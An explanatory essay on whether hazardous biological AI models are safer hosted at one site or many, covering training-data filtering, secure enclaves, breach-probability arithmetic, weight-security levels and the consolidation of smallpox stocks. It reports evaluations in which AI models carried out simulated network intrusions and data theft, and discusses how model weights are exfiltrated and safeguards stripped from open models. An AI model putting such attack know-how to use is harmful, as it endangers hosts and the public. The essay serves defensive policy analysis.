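# Centralized versus federated hosting of hazardous biological AI models

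## What is being hosted, and what centralized and federated mean

Biological AI models learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences, protein structures or laboratory measurements of viruses, and predict or design biological sequences or their properties. Scientists use them to look for drugs, interpret mutations and prepare vaccines, but a few could also help a malicious user design a dangerous pathogen. Several biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed keeping those few in controlled computing environments, where approved scientists can use them but cannot copy them out. Hosting is centralized if one organisation runs a single environment for everybody, and federated if several institutions each run their own under common rules. The choice matters because a leak cannot be undone.

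### How the models work, and why a few are hazardous

Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built with Stanford University, the chip company NVIDIA and other partners. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next letter of a sequence, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called the model weights, to improve the predictions. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the code that runs them can use and alter the model on their own computers without anyone monitoring them.

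People use such models mainly for scoring and design. To score a mutation, a researcher enters the normal gene and the mutated version, and the model returns a likelihood for each. If the mutated version is much less likely, the mutation probably damages something that evolution has preserved. EvolutionaryScale's announcement *ESM3* gives an example of design, in which the company used its protein model of that name to create a new fluorescent protein. The team gave the model the structure of a few pieces from the core of natural fluorescent proteins, and the model generated sequences for the team to test in the laboratory. Among the first 96 designs tested, the team found a dim protein unlike anything in nature. They ran the model again from that design and tested 96 more. The best of these glowed about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matched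 its nearest known relative.

These same uses create the hazard. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want those predictions, but so might someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. They also stress that many biological tools add little risk. They place a model that predicts whether two proteins will bind to each other at the low end of risk, and at the high end a model that learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and whose developers have checked it against new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

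Existing models are some way from the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a study in which scientists used the Evo models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. When the journal *Science* published the study in August 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported both hopes for medicine and the worry that the technology could someday produce dangerous pathogens. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then proved functional. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the policy institute RAND, pointed out in an interview that even with a design, an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. The argument for guarding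 these models rests more on the abilities they are likely to gain than on harm that anyone has already done with them.

### What the training data has to do with it

Two developers have tested the effect of leaving viral data out of a model's training. EvolutionaryScale released a small version of ESM3 for anyone to download. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company first removed virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. The company also trained a twin with the same computing budget but no filter, and compared both models' predictions of how mutations change proteins with laboratory measurements. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.28 for the unfiltered twin and 0.17 for the filtered model, which is no better than a standard table of common amino-acid substitutions. For other proteins,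 the correlations were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.45. The filter therefore weakened predictions mainly for viral proteins. But even the unfiltered twin's correlation of 0.28 is weak, and on another viral task, predicting the shapes of proteins, filtering lowered the score only from 0.60 to 0.56 out of 1.

Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of any viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). The model predicted such genomes badly. Its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect people, although it did well on bacterial and human proteins.

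In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which proposes ranking pathogen data by risk, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) take the two results as early evidence that data on human-infecting viruses is important for making a model hazardous. They are less sure which kinds of viral data matter most, since some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without measurements of what each variant does. The protection from leaving viral data out of training is also not permanent, because they report that further training on such data restored some of Evo 2's missing ability.

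Leaving data out also has a drawback, because a model that can't make useful predictions about human viruses is of little help to someone designing a vaccine against one. Those researchers need a model that can make those predictions, and somebody has to host it safely.

### Open release and hosted access

A developer who wants to share a model can publish its code, training data and weights. Carter and Butchello explain that the code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge the method, while the code and data together let a competent team with enough computing power build an equivalent model. The weights and code together give others the finished model.

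Nobody can reverse this last step, because people who have downloaded the weights can copy them, share them and remove any safeguards the developer built in. Some version will probably remain in circulation even if the developer later withdraws the model. Guerra's team at RAND tested several openly released models and found that removing their safeguards was simple and cheap. Brixi and colleagues published the weights, code and data for Evo 2, so its safety depends on what they left out of training, and they cannot add new controls to the released model.

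Many of these models are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of the tools the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source, and they found no correlation between how open a tool was and how much it could help in misuse. Hosting cannot restrict access to a model that has already been widely downloaded, so it is an option only for new models and for versions of existing ones that their developers have held back.

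The simplest form of hosting is an application programming interface, or API. The user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the host's computers, and the user receives only the answer. The host (the organisation that runs the service and is responsible for its security) can count queries, screen them for requests about high-risk pathogens, keep a log, ask a user for an explanation and close an account. Managed access means restricting a tool to users who pass checks, with stricter checks for riskier tools, and an API makes these restrictions enforceable. Google DeepMind, for example, offers a version of its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 to anyone through an API, but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. Carter and Butchello add that an API can widen access, since many biologists lack the computers and programming skill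 to run a large model.

An API limits users to the requests the host has planned for. Scientists who want to test how a model works, combine it with their own programs or train it further on sensitive data usually need more access than that.

### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave gives them that room. It is a locked-down computing environment where users who have passed checks work with a model or data that they cannot take away. Health researchers, who use enclaves for patient records, call one a trusted research environment. (Computer engineers also use "enclave" for a protected area inside a chip, which is a different thing.) The principle is that users bring their code to the protected material, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this could work for pathogen data and for the models that learn from it. In order, a user would meet these steps:

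1. Vetting. The host checks who the applicant is, where they work and why they need access. The applicant and their institution sign an agreement that forbids dangerous uses, and some hosts also require a training course.
2. Project approval. Reviewers look at the particular piece of work. A vaccine group might get permission to rank mutations in one viral protein, and that permission would not cover anything else. The host then makes available only the material that the project needs.
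3. Isolated computing. The user works on a virtual machine that accepts no connections from the internet and on which the host controls what software anyone can install. The system blocks the export of weights if the model has learned from high-hazard data.
4. Logging. The host records who did what and when. Some health enclaves publish a log of every job that users run on real data. Software can also flag odd behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or a sudden surge in the volume of data a user requests.
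5. Output checking. Reviewers inspect results before they leave. Health enclaves do this to protect patients' privacy, and a biological enclave would add a search for dangerous sequences and for protocols that someone could follow.

Health researchers organise these controls under a scheme called the Five Safes. Safe people covers vetting, and safe projects covers approval. Safe data means holding only the data the work requires and guarding the riskier material more strictly. Safe settings covers the isolated computers and their logs, and safe outputs covers checking results before they leave.

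Bloomfield and colleagues cite working health enclaves such as OpenSAFELY in England as evidence that the approach scales, but acknowledge that none of their examples involves large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power than most enclaves have. Output checking also looks harder for a design model than for patient records. An epidemiologist usually wants a table of averages, and a checker can learn to recognise a safe one, but a protein designer wants the sequence itself in order to make it in a laboratory. Releasing only summary statistics would keep the enclave secure but make it of little use for design. If checkers released sequences, safety would depend on someone's judgement of a sequence that may resemble nothing in the reference databases.

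### Four functions that can be central or distributed

A hosting arrangement involves at least four functions, and its designers can centralize some of them while distributing the others, so it need not be wholly centralized or wholly federated.

| Function | Central version | Distributed version |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | One site stores the model | Several sites store copies or parts |
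| Vetting users | One office approves people for every site | Each site approves its own users |
| Monitoring use | One team sees all the logs | Each site sees only its own logs |
| Checking outputs | One group reviews every release | Each site's staff review their own |

For instance, several universities could each hold a copy of the model while one national office decides who may log in. Bloomfield and colleagues outline the reverse, in which the US Congress would fund an enclave platform that small laboratories could use, while institutional or regional committees would review how researchers classify their data.

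Spreading hosting across several sites probably weakens monitoring more than any other function. Someone who divides a suspicious series of queries among five sites may look ordinary at each one. The sites could pool their logs, or they could use federated learning, one of the tools Bloomfield and colleagues list, to jointly train a system to detect misuse without pooling raw records. Despite its name, federated learning is a way to train a model, not to host one.

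For storage, the first function, risk depends on what each site holds as well as on the number of sites. Suppose four institutes store laboratory data on four families of virus. If every institute keeps all four sets, the holdings are replicated, and a thief who breaks into any one institute gets everything. If each institute keeps data on a different family, the holdings are partitioned, and the same break-in exposes a quarter of the data. However, a scientist who needs all four sets must then deal with four hosts, and because some sets may be more dangerous than others, a breach at one institute could still do nearly as much harm as losing all four. Federated hosting of a single model normally means replication, since a site needs all the weights to run the model by itself. Each new site then adds another complete copy to protect, and the resulting increase in the chance of a leak can be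 calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The case for one site and the case for many

A single site is easier to audit because it has one security system to test and one set of logs to read. Cost also favours a single site. Bloomfield and colleagues note that good enclaves are expensive, especially with AI-scale computing, and Carter and Butchello warn that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to keep up even basic checks on users. But a site that holds every hazardous model is a more valuable target than any one member of a network. One successful intrusion or one corrupt administrator could expose them all, and an outage would stop everyone's work. If the site's vetting favours famous institutions, a scientist at a new laboratory in a poorer country has nowhere else to apply.

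Hosting a model at many sites spreads the load of computing and review, and the other sites can keep running when one goes down. It may also involve more people who understand the risks. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that expertise in biology is scattered across universities, hospitals and public-health laboratories, and that early access for a small circle of partners would miss much of it. But sites differ. One host might fix a software flaw within a day while another takes a month, and an applicant rejected by a careful host can try a laxer one. Where every site has the full weights, a thief needs to get into only one of them, and will presumably pick the weakest.

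## How the number of sites changes the chance of a leak

Suppose that each site holding a copy of a model has a chance p of a breach in any given year, so that its chance of getting through the year safely is 1 − p. If there are n sites, and a breach at one has no bearing on the others, the chance that they all get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one breach is what remains:

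P(at least one breach) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, the annual chance of a breach at one site, for an enclave that hosts biological AI models, so the values here are hypothetical. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1% for one site and 18% for twenty. If p is 3%, the chance for twenty sites is 46%. Multiplying n by p approximates this well when the numbers are small. For twenty sites at 1% it gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two breaches twice. Over ten years at 1%, one site has about a 10% chance of a breach and twenty sites have about an 87% chance.

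### What a breach costs

How much the number of sites matters depends on what each site holds. We can compare three ways of storing the same material by assuming that each site has a 1% chance of a breach each year and that a leak of all the material would do 100 units of harm.

| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Harm from one breach | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 100 | 1 |
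| 20 sites, partitioned | 18% | 5 | 1 |
| 20 sites, replicated | 18% | 100 | 18 |

In this example, 20 sites each have an independent 1% chance of being breached, and a leak of all the material causes 100 units of harm. If the material is divided equally among the sites, there are more breaches on average than with a single site, but each exposes only a twentieth of the material, so the expected harm is the same (20 × 1% × 5 = 1). If every site holds a full copy, there is an 18% chance of at least one breach, and further breaches expose nothing new, so the expected harm is 18. Adding sites therefore multiplies the expected harm only if each new site holds another full copy.

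Partitioning also makes the theft of all the material very unlikely, because a thief would have to break into all twenty sites. This protection matters little if one part accounts for most of the danger.

### The central site as a richer target

The table gives the single site the same 1% chance of a breach as each of the others, which may be too low, since thieves will try harder to get into a more valuable target. Whether twenty copies are safer depends on how much likelier a breach of the central site is than a breach of any one copy.

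If each of twenty copies has a 1% yearly chance of a breach, hosting them is safer than using one central site only if the central site's yearly chance is above 18%, about 18 times that of each copy. This break-even ratio is about 15 if each copy's chance is 3%, and nearly 20 if it is 0.1%. In general, it is a little below the number of copies. Replacing one site with two copies reduces the risk if the central site is about twice as likely to be breached as each copy would be, which is plausible, but twenty copies require a much larger difference.

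It is also hard to see why a central site would be 18 times as likely to be breached as each site with a full copy, because a full copy is as valuable to a thief as the original. The argument from target value works much better for partitioned holdings, because each site has less worth stealing. The break-even ratio there is 1, so partitioning lowers the expected harm if the central site is even slightly more likely to be breached than each smaller site.

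### The same arithmetic for vetting

The formula applies to vetting applicants as well as securing sites. Suppose ten hosts each run their own checks, and each would wrongly approve a particular malicious applicant 5% of the time. If the applicant can try all ten, the chance that at least one approves them is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a single vetting office, the chance is 5%.

Adding gates makes it less likely that a legitimate researcher is refused everywhere. If each gate wrongly refuses 10% of legitimate researchers, one gate shuts out one in ten, two independent gates shut out one in a hundred, and ten shut out almost nobody. On these numbers, a single office with an independent appeal panel is a reasonable compromise, because it cuts wrongful refusals from 10% to 1% while raising a malicious applicant's chance of approval from 5% to just under 10%.

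In practice, the hosts' vetting decisions are not independent. A malicious applicant with a genuine post at a respected university may pass at all ten hosts, while one with a clumsily forged letter may pass at none, so the 40% is probably too high. Hosts can lower the chance further by sharing their refusals, although a mistaken refusal would then count against an honest researcher at every host. Passing the vetting also does not give a malicious user the weights, because the enclave's other controls still apply.

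### An earlier use of the formula, for laboratory escapes

Biosecurity researchers argued over this formula a decade ago. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) estimated the chance that research on making bird flu spread between mammals would release a virus through a worker's undetected infection. US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four undetected or unreported infections in high-containment laboratories. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated over those seven years, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the formula gives an 18% chance of at least one escape.

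A worst-case estimate uses the official risk assessment for a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas, which put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, or 2.4% a year. At that rate, ten laboratories over ten years have a 91% chance of at least one escape.

Much of the dispute was about p. With only four events, the standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, which puts the total for ten laboratories over ten years between 5% and 40%. Klotz and Sylvester thought their 0.2% was too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who did some of the research in question, thought it was too high, and calculated how long his own laboratory could expect to run before an infection escaped. Klotz (2015) replied in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time* that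 an expected time means little without a stated probability, and that the risk comes from all the laboratories doing such work over all the years they do it.

The US government later cut its estimate of the chance of a leak from the Kansas laboratory from about 70% to 0.11% over the same 50 years. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, and Klotz and Sylvester quote one of its reasons, "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

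The harm from an escape is at least as uncertain as its probability. Klotz (2019) multiplied likelihood by deaths for one laboratory in one year and got either 8,700 or 109 expected deaths, depending on the fatality rate he assumed.

These disputes affect a comparison between one site and twenty less than they affect any absolute estimate, because an error in p or in the harm applies to both cases. The ratio between the two stays close to 20 as long as p is small. The more serious difference between laboratory escapes and model theft is that escapes are accidents, whereas a thief chooses which site to attack.

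### Where the simple formula goes wrong

Sites that run the same software can all be breached through the same bug, which engineers call a common-mode failure. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives examples, including the WannaCry attack, which exploited a flaw in widely used software and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

Suppose half of each site's 1% yearly risk comes from a flaw that opens all twenty sites at once. The chance of at least one breach in a year then falls from 18% to about 10%, because more of the breaches happen in the same year. This is an improvement if each site holds a full copy, since twenty thefts of the same model are no worse than one. It is worse if the holdings are partitioned among the sites, because the expected harm stays at 1 unit while the yearly chance of losing everything rises from almost zero to 0.5%.

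Running different software at each site protects partitioned holdings but does little for copies, because a thief needs a usable flaw at only one site. Variety helps much more inside a single site, where the thief has to get past every layer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most valuable AI models, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between facilities. If each device fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time.

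The formula also assumes that the number of attempts grows with the number of sites. But a thief with enough money for twenty attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has the same 18% chance of succeeding at least once whether all twenty target one site or each targets a different site. More sites do bring more careless staff, more misconfigured servers and more attempts by opportunists who try every address they can find.

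A thief with a choice will also look for the weakest site. If nineteen sites each have a 1% chance of a leak and one has a 10% chance, the total chance is 26%. Closing the weak site lowers it to 17%, a bigger reduction than closing nine of the others. RAND's list of 38 methods of attack includes targeting extra, less secure copies, and even at a fairly basic level of security it recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. It also describes the breach of the password company LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix became available.

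Adding sites increases the number of insiders who could steal the model's weights. If each site needs five administrators, twenty sites need a hundred. If each administrator has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights, whether for money, out of anger or under threat, the yearly chance of a theft rises from 0.5% with one site to almost 10% with twenty. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people an organisation can safely trust with its weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, which a network of twenty full copies could hardly achieve. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive action lowers the risk considerably, because a corrupt administrator then needs an accomplice, but a small site may struggle to find enough staff.

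The calculations so far assume that every site has the same chance p of a breach, whatever it spends. Suppose that twenty sites have to share a fixed budget, and that a site with a twentieth of the money is twenty times as likely to be breached. Each site then has a 20% chance of a breach in a year, and the chance of at least one breach is 99%. This is too pessimistic, because some protection is cheap. RAND points out that organisations get a lot of it by using modern cloud providers. But if all twenty hosts rent from the same provider, they are all exposed to that provider's flaws.

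Hosting the model at more than one site clearly reduces outages. If a single site is down 2% of the time, its users lose about a week a year. With two sites that fail independently, both are down at once for only three or four hours a year, but the second site roughly doubles the chance of a leak. Going from two sites to twenty adds almost no reliability, though the extra sites may still be useful for sharing the work. If the only worry is permanent loss of the model, an encrypted offline backup would be enough.

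### What strong security demands of a host

A host can lower p, but each step costs more than the one before. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop, and lists measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, ordinary commercial security products |
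| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups with good resources, insiders | Software that makes copying the weights hard, checks on staff, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights even while in use, four layers |
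| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND offers these security levels as rough benchmarks rather than a standard, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against anybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. For a hazardous biological model, SL3 looks like a sensible minimum because it is the lowest level that covers terrorists and insiders. SL4 and SL5 become relevant if theft by governments is also a concern.

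In 2024 RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible to achieve with existing tools. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an industry effort to make it possible, and says that current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues, who are part of that effort, aim for 2028 or 2029. Their draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It allows several enclaves for the same weights, but each must be in a single building with no direct network connection to the others. Every building needs shielded walls, double-door entrances, alarms and pairs of highly vetted staff. Hosts must plan much of this years ahead, so each additional site repeats a slow and expensive project.

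RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run already-trained models, and concludes that engineers can build them now with proven technologies, including data diodes (devices that let information flow in only one direction). The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for most other purposes.

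Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding wherever the weights are, and allow only code tested and signed in advance. These limits would remove much of the advantage an enclave has over an API for biologists.

Limiting how fast data can leave a site also protects small models less than large ones. RAND's analysis is mainly about large language models, whose weights take up terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, calls such weights uniquely defensible, partly because so much data is hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Biological models can be far smaller. Evo 2's 40 billion weights would fill about 80 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a host allowed out 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than six years to extract a two-terabyte model, about three months for one the size of Evo 2, and just over two days for one with a billion weights. Thiergart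 and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send, and that otherwise the host needs other controls.

Hosts of biological models can also slow the extraction of weights by limiting the output rate, because many useful outputs are small. A protein design is typically a few hundred letters, so a host that only returned designs could set the limit at 100 bytes a second. Extracting a model the size of Evo 2 would then take about 25 years, and the billion-weight model more than seven months. This limit doesn't work for users who need large outputs, and hosts would still need to check outputs to stop dangerous designs from leaving.

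### Attacks are getting cheaper

All these estimates treat p as fixed, but AI is probably raising it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that its estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat that trend by a wide margin.

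AISI also runs a simulated attack, called The Last Ones, that resembles the theft of a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task. The AI has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network, in 32 steps that include stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI reported in May that a later version had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

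These networks were small, had nobody defending them, and gave the AI its initial access, so the results do not give a value of p for a guarded enclave. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, a blog post about the April results, Bowley (2026) calculated that a human expert would still do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. That may have been right at the time, but it could change quickly. Within about a month, a new version of the same model raised the success rate from three in ten attempts to six in ten, which halves the cost of each success if the price of an attempt stays the same.

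Cheaper attacks weaken one defence of a network with many sites. A thief who can afford only a few attempts has to choose among the sites, so extra copies may not lead to many more attempts. If the thief can use AI to attack every site at once, each copy adds another attempt, and the formula fits better. If cheaper attacks raised every site's yearly risk from 1% to 3%, the yearly chance of at least one breach would rise by 2 percentage points for a single site, but from about 18% to 46% for a network of twenty copies.

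Defenders can use the same tools. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several advanced models to search a test version of the institute's cloud platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Hosts with security engineers who can act on such findings will benefit most, which is another reason to expect p to vary between a well-funded site and a small one.

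## Smallpox and rinderpest viruses: reducing the number of laboratories that hold them

Officials have twice had to reduce the number of laboratories holding a dangerous virus from dozens to a few. They did this with the smallpox virus in the 1970s and 1980s, and have been doing the same since 2011 with the virus that causes rinderpest, a cattle disease. In both cases, each laboratory in effect held a copy of the same hazard, because one live sample from any of them could be enough to start an outbreak.

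### From 75 smallpox laboratories to two

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but many laboratories still had the virus, called variola. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories had it in 1975. The review *Smallpox* puts the starting number at 76 and says that six were left by May 1980, when the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, accepted that the disease was gone. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa had one laboratory each in 1981, and by 1984 only two remained, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Russian stock moved in 1994 to a research centre called VECTOR in Koltsovo, Siberia, according to the National Academies' *Assessment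 of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999).

In 1978 a laboratory strain of smallpox killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England who did not work with the virus. Researchers on the floor below hers were growing the virus. An official inquiry concluded that she had caught their strain, most likely through air from a badly maintained duct between the floors. Other experts disputed the route and a court acquitted the university of safety offences, so it is still unclear how the virus reached her. She was the last person known to have died of smallpox.

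WHO had no power to seize a national laboratory's samples, so it relied on persuasion. The Independent described in 2014 how laboratories either destroyed their stocks or gave them to WHO, which built up a library of strains and divided it equally between the two remaining centres. The option of giving samples to WHO probably made laboratories more willing to agree, because their strains would not be lost to science. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* says that the Assembly directed in 1980 that only two international centres should keep the virus, and a WHO committee then reviewed progress every year until 1984. About 70 laboratories had already given up their stocks before that resolution. Most of them presumably had little use for the virus as the disease disappeared, and the Birmingham case gave them another reason to give it up.

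### Why two sites

If leaks were the only concern, one site would be better than two, since a second full copy roughly doubles the chance of a leak. WHO divided the strains between the two centres, but this does little to reduce the risk because a thief could start an outbreak with a strain from either.

The reason for a second site was probably political. Variola is a potential weapon, and by 1984 the only remaining holders were two Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither had much reason to trust the other with the world's only stock, and a single neutral site would have required both to give theirs up. With one centre each, both kept the virus for defensive research and accepted the same duties. The same argument was not applied to every country, since Britain and South Africa gave up their stocks.

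WHO still works to keep this balance. Two representatives of VECTOR attended its 2017 inspection of CDC as observers, but they could not attend the inspectors' private discussions or the session where the team presented its results. According to WHO (2018), the invitation was meant to share good practice and keep the inspections equal and impartial.

A second site also protects against losing the collection in a fire or freezer failure. But a third or fourth would have added little protection, and each would have needed its own maximum-containment laboratory and international inspections.

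### What the inspectors check

WHO teams inspected both centres in 1999 and 2000 in response to member states' concerns, as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) records. Since 2007 the Assembly has required an inspection of each centre every two years. The inspections cover 16 areas, including staff training, inventory, emergency plans, transport, waste and security.

The 2017 visit to CDC took five days. Inspectors spent one day going through the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the sample store and the isolation hospital for exposed staff, and two inspectors entered the restricted long-term store. The team checked the inventory, which US regulators verify every year and CDC keeps in an electronic database that logs changes automatically. They also read incident reports, chose a past transfer of material and watched the security footage of it to see whether staff had followed the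 written procedure. They found nothing that needed immediate correction. The smaller problems included some training records that lacked the trainer's signature.

WHO schedules these visits for the annual shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. The 2017 team therefore saw no practical work and had to judge how people handle the virus from documents and recorded video.

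Some of the visits have been late. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none at CDC for three years from May 2019. The pandemic probably explains much of the delay. The schedule has since recovered, with visits to VECTOR in November 2025 and CDC in spring 2026. At CDC, WHO (2026) again found nothing that needed immediate correction.

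### The dispute over destroying the last stocks

In 1986 a WHO committee favoured destroying both remaining collections of smallpox virus once scientists had preserved the virus's genetic information in a safe form. Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that the committee's ten members agreed unanimously in September 1994 that the danger of an accident or of biological warfare outweighed the value of research. The World Health Assembly accepted the advice in 1996 and set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction.

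Both stocks survived past that date. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003), the Assembly in 1999 allowed the two centres to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest while research continued, and in 2002 it extended the permission. When the subject came up again in 2005, the United States and Russia both spoke in favour of keeping the virus, according to The BMJ's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*. According to Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026), a 2010 review for WHO found that the stocks served no essential public-health purpose. In 2011 the Assembly repeated that the virus should be destroyed, but set no date.

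Much of the argument is about whether live virus is still useful. Supporters of destruction argue that scientists already have the full genome and can make vaccines without variola. In 2018 WHO's advisory committee largely agreed that vaccines didn't require live virus, but it split over whether diagnostic tests still did, and most members thought drug development did. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) explains that US regulators had just approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, and that the committee wanted a second one that worked differently.

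The other main disagreement is about whether the virus exists outside the two official collections. If an undeclared stock exists, destroying the official ones leaves the danger in place and removes a means of testing treatments. If there is none, the two collections are a large part of the danger. In 2005 Georges Benjamin, the head of the American Public Health Association, put the chance of smallpox virus outside the two centres at "not zero, but low". He thought only a return of the disease would justify the research.

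Donald Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, told The Independent in 2014, "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it." The campaign network PHM has also repeatedly called for destruction, and points out in *Smallpox eradication* that inspectors still find things to improve at both sites. *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, an opinion article in The Scientist, adds the political argument that a country known to hold the virus is an easy target for false rumours, and mentions claims that laboratories in Ukraine caused the international mpox outbreak.

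Supporters of keeping the virus have prevailed so far. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the committee now advises, by consensus, keeping it for work on smallpox and its relative mpox. The Assembly endorsed this in 2024 and plans its next review for 2029, so the temporary permission that was supposed to end by 2002 will have lasted at least 30 years. Distrust may also have helped delay destruction, since neither country could be sure that the other had destroyed everything.

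### What consolidation missed

In mid-2014, staff at a US government laboratory found smallpox virus that nobody had counted. WHO's 2019 report says that 16 old vials were labelled variola or suspected of containing it. Six contained variola DNA, and all six still held live virus. Sequencing showed three known strains and one new to science, which the official collection lacked. Staff later destroyed the vials in front of WHO witnesses.

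According to Haslam's blog post *The FBI's Hunt for Missing Ebola Samples at Fort Detrick*, the smallpox vials dated from the 1950s. They were in a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland, among a dozen cardboard boxes that also contained other pathogens. Haslam also writes that other laboratories had found forgotten smallpox samples in their freezers. The Maryland vials went uncounted for more than 30 years after eradication, although the United States was one of the two official holders. WHO's inspections could not have found them because its teams visit only the two approved centres.

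Concentrating the virus also left it exposed to accidents at those centres. On 17 September 2019 a gas explosion at VECTOR blew out windows and badly burned a worker, according to Wikiwand's *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology VECTOR*. The explosion happened in a decontamination room that a contractor was renovating. WHO inspectors had visited seven months earlier. The next visit on WHO's list was in October 2023, four years after the explosion, and WHO later reported that the inspectors found the smallpox stock secure. The explosion does not show that VECTOR was careless with the virus, but it does show that a highly guarded site can have an ordinary accident.

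Controlling the stocks also fails once others can recreate the virus. In 2016, scientists told WHO's advisers that they had rebuilt horsepox, a virus related to variola, from synthetic DNA. WHO tries to deal with this through rules on DNA. No laboratory apart from the two centres may hold more than 20% of the variola genome, and nobody may try to produce live virus from DNA. The 20% limit is a form of partitioning, but the full sequence is public, so the rule limits only physical DNA. WHO also depends on each country to write the rules into its own laws or guidelines.

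### Rinderpest: 35 countries with virus in their freezers

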